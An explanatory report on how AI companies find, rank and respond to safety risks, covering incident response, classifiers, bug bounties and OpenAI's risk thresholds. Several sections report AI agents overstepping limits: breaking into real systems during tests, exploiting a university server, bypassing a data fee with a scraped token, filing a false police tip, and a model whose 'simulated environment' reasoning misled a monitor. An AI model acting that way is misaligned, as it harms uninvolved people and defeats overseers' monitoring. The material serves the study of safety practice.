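# How AI companies prioritise and respond to known safety risks under external pressure

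## What is a known safety risk, and what does responding to it involve?

AI companies often learn that something is wrong with a product before anyone outside does. Their staff test models (the trained programs that produce text, images or actions) before release, read users' complaints afterwards and run automated filters over conversations. The problems they find range from chatbots that flatter people in distress to agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) that escape the closed environments their developers built for them. Well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026 involve OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Character.AI (chatbots that play characters) and xAI (Grok).

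What these companies do with such knowledge is still disputed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped a test. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Two months later, Mills (2026) described similar worries among staff at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

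### Known and unnoticed risks

A known risk is a danger that someone inside the company had recorded or reported before the response under discussion, for example in an engineer's test log, a support ticket or an e-mail to an executive. The question is then what people did about it. If no such record exists, the risk went unnoticed, and any fault lies in how hard the company looked for it.

It can be unclear whether a large company knows about a risk, because one team may know about it when another does not. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one team had seen early signs of trouble that the leaders handling a later security incident were unaware of. Such a risk is known from the day the team writes it down. A long delay in responding may therefore reflect poor internal communication as easily as reluctance to act, and outsiders can rarely tell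 which.

US product-safety law is stricter about when a firm counts as knowing of a risk. Under *Imputed knowledge* (2014), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as informed once the information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to grasp its significance. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) lists the material a firm should weigh when it judges whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, including customer complaints, test reports, lawsuits, injury reports and information from other companies. The imputed-knowledge rule dates from 1978 and concerns consumer products, so it is only a comparison for AI. It covers what a company should have known but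 didn't, which the definition of a known risk leaves out. Under that definition, a company that keeps few records will appear to have known less.

A general warning also does not show that anyone knew of a particular fault. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document on how the company manages severe risks, lists cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as dangers of its most advanced models. That list is little evidence that anyone had seen a particular model misbehave in a particular way.

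### Public use and internal testing

People harmed by a product in public use usually have their own evidence, such as chat logs and screenshots, so a journalist or lawyer can build a case without the company's help. But when harm arises during internal testing, the company holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders learn of it if the company tells them, if an employee leaks it, or if the test reaches someone else's systems, as an OpenAI evaluation did in July 2026. External pressure may therefore come late, or never, for a serious danger that is still confined to the company.

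Official definitions differ in how they treat risks found during testing. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, proposes calling an event that causes harm an "AI incident" and one that could cause harm an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces the same division through legislation. The European Union's AI Act defines "serious incidents" as events in which harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company using the European definition alone could see a model behave alarmingly in testing and have no serious incident to report, even though it would know about the risk.

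Anthropic notes in its endorsement of SB 53 that the law requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI applies its own framework to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model evades oversight.

### The path of a response

Companies borrow the outline of a response from computer security, where NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes guidance on handling incidents. AI practice is less settled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". The table shows the usual order of steps and the teams that most often handle each step, though in a small company the same few people may handle several.

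| Stage | What happens | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A complaint, alert, test result or staff warning arrives | Trust and safety (users' reports), security (intrusions), research (test results) |
| Triage | Staff discard false alarms and rate the severity of the rest | The receiving team or an on-call response lead |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses to act, wait or accept the risk | Product or research heads; for grave matters, senior executives with legal and safety advice |
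| Mitigation | Engineers change the product or the procedure | Product, research and security engineers |
| Check | Testers find out whether the change works | Safety researchers, sometimes outside testers |
| Disclosure | The company tells the public, a regulator or the people harmed | Legal, policy and communications |

Signals of a safety risk come from people as well as automated monitoring. OpenAI's channels include both, with reports coming from employees, users, regulators and the press. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company asks staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has not resolved. Automated alerts alone would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

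Triage means sorting these reports by urgency and severity to decide which to investigate today and which to queue. The industry has no common severity scale, so two companies may rank the same complaint differently.

The decision must be made by someone who can accept losses on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risk reports and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. Some decisions can't wait for a meeting, so companies write rules for them in advance. After its July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI told responders to pause an activity that sets off the most severe kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

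A mitigation is any change meant to reduce the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety documents, includes examples from the chipmaker NVIDIA: restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version, or withdrawing the model. Such steps can contain harm within hours, but removing the cause may require retraining and take much longer.

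Checking whether a repair worked is the easiest stage to skip, but without a test nobody can know whether it did. The incident section of OpenAI's framework covers finding the root cause, then longer-term solutions, a retrospective "if needed" and external reporting. It lists no separate test of the repair, although OpenAI commits elsewhere in the framework to assessing how well its safeguards work.

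Disclosure is nominally the last step in responding to a risk, but it may come earlier because a law can require a first report while engineers are still looking for the cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for this information beyond the company, including preventing a repeat, spotting new risks and judging whether safeguards work.

Responsibility for a serious case moves between departments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI says its response leads and on-call staff coordinate with research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Boards of directors mostly oversee this work from a distance. Team names are a poor guide to who does what because companies reorganise. For example, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tracked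 catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Where external pressure comes from

External pressure is action by people outside a company's chain of command that makes inaction harmful to the company. Former employees and journalists cannot force a company to act, but they can embarrass it, which makes it harder to hire, raise money or win customers. They may have a larger effect by giving information to people who have the power to force the company to act.

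Users can leave, business customers can cancel contracts, app stores can remove a product, and public bodies can refuse to buy it. Courts can award damages and order a company to change its conduct. A lawsuit takes up money and management time long before judgment, and it can make internal documents public. Even a small award can matter as precedent, as when Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy.

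Regulators can investigate, demand records, fine a company or suspend a service. Italy's data protection authority effectively suspended ChatGPT in 2023, when its order led OpenAI to block the service in the country. Ministers can summon executives and threaten a ban, and legislatures can pass new laws. SB 53, for example, introduced reporting duties, protected whistleblowers and set monetary penalties for developers that break their published commitments.

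In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify responses to AI incidents in 6,893 entries from three public databases. They found legal, regulatory or enforcement action in 33.5% to 44.6% of entries, depending on the database. These figures are rough and probably overstate how common such action is among all responses, since each entry rests on one news article and reporters cover lawsuits more readily than engineering fixes.

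The event that puts pressure on a company can also be its first warning of a risk. If a company first learns of a fault from a journalist's question, the risk was not known beforehand, and a quick repair is no evidence of how the company treats warnings that come without outside pressure.

### Four intervals

Dates make cases comparable. Two of the intervals below measure the response from the trigger, a dated outside event such as a news report, lawsuit or summons.

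In an invented example, a company's chatbot answers health questions. On 3 March a support worker logs several complaints that the chatbot recommends dangerous combinations of medicines, but the company changes nothing. On 2 June a newspaper publishes the story, and the next day the company says it takes safety seriously. On 12 June engineers add a filter that blocks questions about combining drugs, but users soon find they can get around it by misspelling a drug's name. On 14 July the company tells its regulator and the affected users about the March complaints. On 29 August it releases a retrained model, and tests in October show that the dangerous advice has stopped.

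| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before pressure | First documented internal knowledge | Trigger | 3 March to 2 June: 91 days |
| Time to first measure | Trigger | First concrete change in a product or procedure | 2 June to 12 June: 10 days |
| Time to lasting fix | Trigger | A change that later testing shows to work | 2 June to 29 August: 88 days |
| Time to disclosure | First documented internal knowledge | Telling the public, a regulator or the people harmed | 3 March to 14 July: 133 days |

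The company took ten days if judged by its first measure. A user who asked about medicines in April would count from March and get 101 days. The lasting fix dates from the August release, but nobody could have known that until October. Without later testing, the time to a lasting fix cannot be calculated, however good the repair may have been.

In practice, dates are seldom this clear. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template includes the dates an incident began, was detected and ended, but does not define these terms. The "end" could be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. One remedy they mention is to have whoever files the report mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Journalists normally ask for comment before they publish, and a company may change its product in the meantime, so the date of the inquiry, where available, is a better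 trigger than the date of the article.

### Why a statement is not a measure

The invented company issued a statement on 3 June, but its chatbot kept giving the same advice. The time to first measure excludes statements because they don't change the product or the procedure. Counting them would make almost any company look fast, because a press office can answer within hours.

Some sources count responses differently. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, treats an official public acknowledgement by the responsible party as a "response", according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). That definition suits a study of who accepts responsibility. *What Comes After Harm* (2025), a study of 1,060 incidents, found that the most common kind of response was communication by those responsible, including denials, justifications and apologies, which occurred in 541 of them.

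Popchanovska and colleagues make a distinction closer to the one needed to measure delay. They separate responses that change the system, its use, the organisation or the constraints on it from responses about blame, reputation and legal position. They argue that denial can prolong harm by withholding information that regulators and courts need before they can act. A company can also give both kinds of response at once. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while maintaining that it complied with European privacy law, and the block counts as a response of the first kind whatever the company said about the law.

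Some announcements are hard to tell apart from measures. A warning shown before the chatbot answers is a measure, though a weak one, because it changes the product, while the same warning in a press release is disclosure. A promise to add parental controls counts as a measure once the controls work for users. News reports often blur the difference between promised and working measures, and Popchanovska and colleagues caution that an action in their data may be only an announced commitment.

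## How does a company find out that its AI is causing harm?

Large AI developers use several channels at once to detect harm. In a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, Anthropic lists informal observation by staff during ordinary work, automatic monitoring of its coding tool, security monitoring and a way for outside users to report problems. None of these channels covers everything, and some harms go undetected for months.

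### Classifiers and human reviewers

A classifier is a program that scores each message or agent action for signs of a particular danger, such as a request for help making a weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

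Only software can check every conversation on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Human reviewers see a tiny share of those conversations, but they can read the context and often tell a novelist from someone planning an attack.

A classifier can't detect harmful exchanges in traffic it doesn't check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate them, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous exchange later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

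A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the worst case. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor's verdict reflected that claim. A newer classifier that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

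Even when a flag is correct, the company still has to decide what to do. OpenAI faced this decision with a ChatGPT account in Canada, which it banned months before the owner carried out a mass shooting.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Very few chatbot users are planning serious harm. When the share who are (the base rate) is this low, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

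Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people, is planning violence and discusses it with the chatbot. The company can make its classifier sensitive, which catches more of these people, or strict, which flags fewer other users. The figures below are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous users flagged | 95% | 70% |
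| Share of harmless users flagged (false-positive rate) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous users flagged | 4,750 | 3,500 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 500,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.9% | about 6.5% |
| Dangerous users missed | 250 | 1,500 |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | about 42,000 hours a week | about 4,500 hours a week |

On the sensitive setting, more than 99 in 100 flags are for harmless people, and the company needs about 1,200 full-time reviewers to read them all. The strict setting needs about 130 reviewers but misses six times as many dangerous people. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a decision about how much to spend on reviewers. It also depends on what follows a flag, because a mistaken police visit can do much more harm than a wrongly blocked answer.

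The 0.1% false-positive rate in the example is not pessimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built against misuse such as help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This is a share of requests, while the rate in the example is a share of users, who each send many requests.

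Companies can reduce the work of searching their records by screening them in stages. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins by its models, it first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

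### Complaints and ratings

Users can report problems that nobody thought to build a classifier for, but only if they recognise the harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness, and someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be very happy with it.

User ratings can even mislead a company about harm. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because people tend to reward agreement. A company that judged the update only by its ratings would have thought it was an improvement.

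People who don't use the product find it harder to report harm than users do. If a stranger uses an image generator to make a fake nude from someone's photograph, the person pictured may have no account and no access to a report button. Safety complaints also often arrive in the same queue as billing complaints, where a support worker has to spot them.

### Testing inside and outside the company

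Internal testing can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, if the testers think of the right situation. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of the four break-ins. Its testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave the model mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. Once they knew what to look for, they could easily reproduce the problem. In a replica of such an exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also built a test based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

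Reviews of old tests can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a break-in from January, which the company might have taken even longer to discover if it had not been preparing records for METR.

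Outside testers can also find harm directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

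### Anthropic's October 2026 review

The break-ins were dramatic enough to stand out in a search. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described smaller cases from its tests and everyday internal use of Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It sorted the behaviour into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's tool for fetching pages.

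In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. In another, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

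The case that drew the most attention involved the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch and the BBC, describes what happened. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to write that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

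Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

By the police's date, 81 days passed between Claude's false tip and the warning. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip for the first 72 days, until 28 September, and disclosure took another nine. The delay was therefore mainly a failure of detection. Whatever its cause, a detective could have spent August following the false lead, but the tip went into spam and never reached investigators. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep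 their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also took some public evaluations offline, stopped running others and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. The company notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It says its new tools blocked all the described cases in tests, but the engineers already knew those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it encouraging that Anthropic had come forward voluntarily but told reporters the episode underscored the need for independent verification.

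### Victims, reporters and databases

The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records but, Fortune reports, didn't know about it and only looked for it after Anthropic called. Victims are often the first to feel a harm, but they may be unable to tell that an AI system caused it, or which company made the system. If the victim is a user, the evidence may be in a private chat history that relatives read only after the user's death. The company may then first hear of the case from the family's lawyer.

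Journalists can connect complaints that a company has handled one at a time. But they favour striking cases backed by documents, so a small harm spread over a million people may get no coverage. The company also already knows about some of the problems they report. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time.

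Incident databases record harms even later, because they draw heavily on press reports. They are most useful for learning from other companies' failures. A developer that reads about a rival's chatbot giving dangerous advice can test its own model with the same questions that day.

### Bounties and independent researchers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws of a kind that the company specifies. Sharma and colleagues used one to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version of Anthropic's filters, nobody found one that qualified. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. A bounty's result therefore depends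 heavily on who takes part, and finding no flaws is weak evidence of safety. A bounty will also miss anything outside its terms, such as a chatbot that encourages an eating disorder.

A company can learn about harm from independent researchers, who choose their own questions. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published 90 days later, as is customary in software security.

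### Why outside reports get lost

Unlike that team, many people who find a flaw don't know whom to tell or how long to wait. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind reporting in software security. Some people stay silent because testing a model's safeguards can breach its terms of use, and they fear losing their account or facing legal action. Others post the flaw on social media, where attackers can also read it. Those who do tell a developer may tell only one, though the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

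Software security had similar problems, and people in the field spent decades building institutions to deal with them. A flaw in a widely used program usually gets a public identifier, so everyone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. Coordination centres pass reports to all the affected vendors. People who find flaws often set a deadline for publishing them, which gives the vendor a reason to respond. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules.

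Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to adopt much of this. They propose a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects. They wrote a position paper and did not count how many reports fail to reach the right people.

Harmful chatbot behaviour is harder to confirm and fix than a software flaw. A security engineer can usually reproduce a software failure by following the reported steps. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer only once in 50 attempts, or only after weeks of conversation with a particular user, so an engineer who tries it twice may close the report. People also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and a developer often can't correct one behaviour without changing others.

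### Which developers accept safety reports

Large developers have long accepted reports of security flaws, such as a way to read another user's chats, but their terms for safety reports are newer and narrower.

OpenAI's bug bounty, launched in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, and sent people who found them to a feedback form. In 2025 the company offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but only to approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. This bounty covered attacks that hijack an agent through text hidden in a web page, but still excluded general jailbreaks.

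Anthropic started an invitation-only safety bounty in August 2024 that paid up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity, and raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025. It also accepts safety reports by email from anyone. In October 2025, Google set up a bounty for attacks that make its AI products act against their users or leak data, but it asks people to report jailbreaks and harmful content through the feedback button in the product. Meta pays for reports of privacy and security flaws in its models, such as ways to extract training data, and has a separate form for reporting harmful output.

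A researcher whose jailbreak worked on all four companies' models would therefore have to report it four times and could expect payment from at most one company.

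## How does a company decide which risks come first?

A company has limited engineers, computing power and executive attention, so it has to rank the risks its staff have recorded. One way is by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Staff can estimate both numbers for a common fault from complaints and logs, but they have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

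Several developers use capability thresholds for the most serious risks. They define in advance which capabilities would make a catastrophe realistic, then test their models for them. Ordinary product policies and tests cover most other harms, so a risk's priority depends heavily on whether it qualifies for a threshold.

### Five criteria at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) sets out how the company selects the risks it watches most closely. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria.

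| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI leads to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI |
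| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm follows at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework as one source of the criteria, so the two companies select risks in similar ways.

Under the second criterion, a danger that nobody can yet test for ranks lower, however grave it is. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a lower-priority group, called Research Categories, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders cannot study it fully. The group also includes the risks that models will deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their own safeguards. OpenAI commits to studying all these risks further and lists a possible response to each.

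OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, which an earlier version tracked. OpenAI says the risk does not fit the framework's criteria and handles it through rules for its models' behaviour and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had downgraded or excluded key risks.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each tracked category, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at Critical creates a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because OpenAI had not used them in its decisions.

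| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
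| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's duties for a model rated High depend on the risk category. It must secure any High model against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company, because a model that can hack might disable the systems that monitor it.

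At the Critical level, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards and controls would be.

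OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a model, having chosen in advance which scores would indicate that it may have reached a threshold. They can follow up with deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

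OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### The Astra assessment

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in August 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. Tests over a few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's previous models had reached High at most.

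OpenAI deliberately acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the Critical level, without waiting for confirmation. Failing a test can show that a model lacks an ability, but passing it does not establish that the model could attack a real, well-defended system. If OpenAI waited for proof, it might spend weeks developing a Critical model under weaker protections. The drawback of acting earlier is that the company loses time whenever its suspicion turns out to be wrong.

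OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training, and said it would invite government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

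The evidence became firmer over the next three weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led exercises, it broke out of a well-protected web browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

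Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after first raising the possibility. OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

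It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its 2025 framework. The framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that this update was still only planned on 18 August. OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls, although the framework called for a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that the requirements it announced on 7 August were that standard. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

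The threshold may not be the only reason for OpenAI's caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, though Astra was not involved. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that a bill introduced in Congress in July would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and that the European Union had just gained powers to inspect models and fine their providers. The public record does not show how OpenAI would have treated the same test results without the break-in and these political developments.

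### The tiers in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the most advanced models. One example is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

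This financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, and 50 deaths is a small fraction of the framework's "thousands". But the framework also counts grave injuries, and its definition of severe harm isn't limited to a single incident.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tier 1 models add little to what is publicly available, or give limited technical help. Tiers 2 and 3 are worded much like High and Critical in the older framework, so Astra's abilities match the Tier 3 description for cyberattacks.

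OpenAI also sets out three tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is evading human control.

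Harmful manipulation, such as running a covert campaign to sway an election, has no tiers. OpenAI says its methods for assessing this risk are at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since a propaganda campaign is easier to recognise in use than in a test. But without tiers, no test result can show that a model is too manipulative to release.

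Before release, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, and adds a safety margin. It records why it accepts the remaining risk and what could invalidate that reasoning.

### Other ways to rank harm

In April 2025, Anthropic published a broader method for assessing harms, alongside its thresholds for catastrophic risks. Staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, as well as effects on people's autonomy. For each, they ask how likely the harm is, how many people and which groups it would affect, how long it would last, how much the AI contributes to it, and whether the company can feasibly reduce it.

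This method can account for a small harm spread over many people, which OpenAI's five criteria tend to exclude. But Anthropic gave no weights for the factors and no score at which it must act, so two careful employees could rank the same two harms in opposite orders, and an outsider could not say that either had broken a rule.

Software security has a numerical scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and those from 9.0 are "critical". The current version is 4.0, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in version 3.1, where the basic score for most flaws is the sum of two parts:

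- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A total loss counts as 0.56.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI. These four values describe where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access it needs and whether a user has to do something.

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a computer, with no password and no action by the user, scores 9.8, which is critical. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The system adds the two to get 9.76 and rounds up. If the attacker must already have local access to the machine, the first 0.85 falls to 0.55 and the score drops to 8.4, which is high.

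Two engineers who agree on the facts will get the same score, so a team can sort hundreds of reports in a morning. But the basic score leaves out how many people use the software, so each security team has to allow for that itself.

A comparable scale for harmful chatbot behaviour would also have to measure how often the behaviour occurs and how vulnerable the user is, and engineers can rarely determine either from the model's code. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would cover part of the problem.

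### A harm spread across a million people

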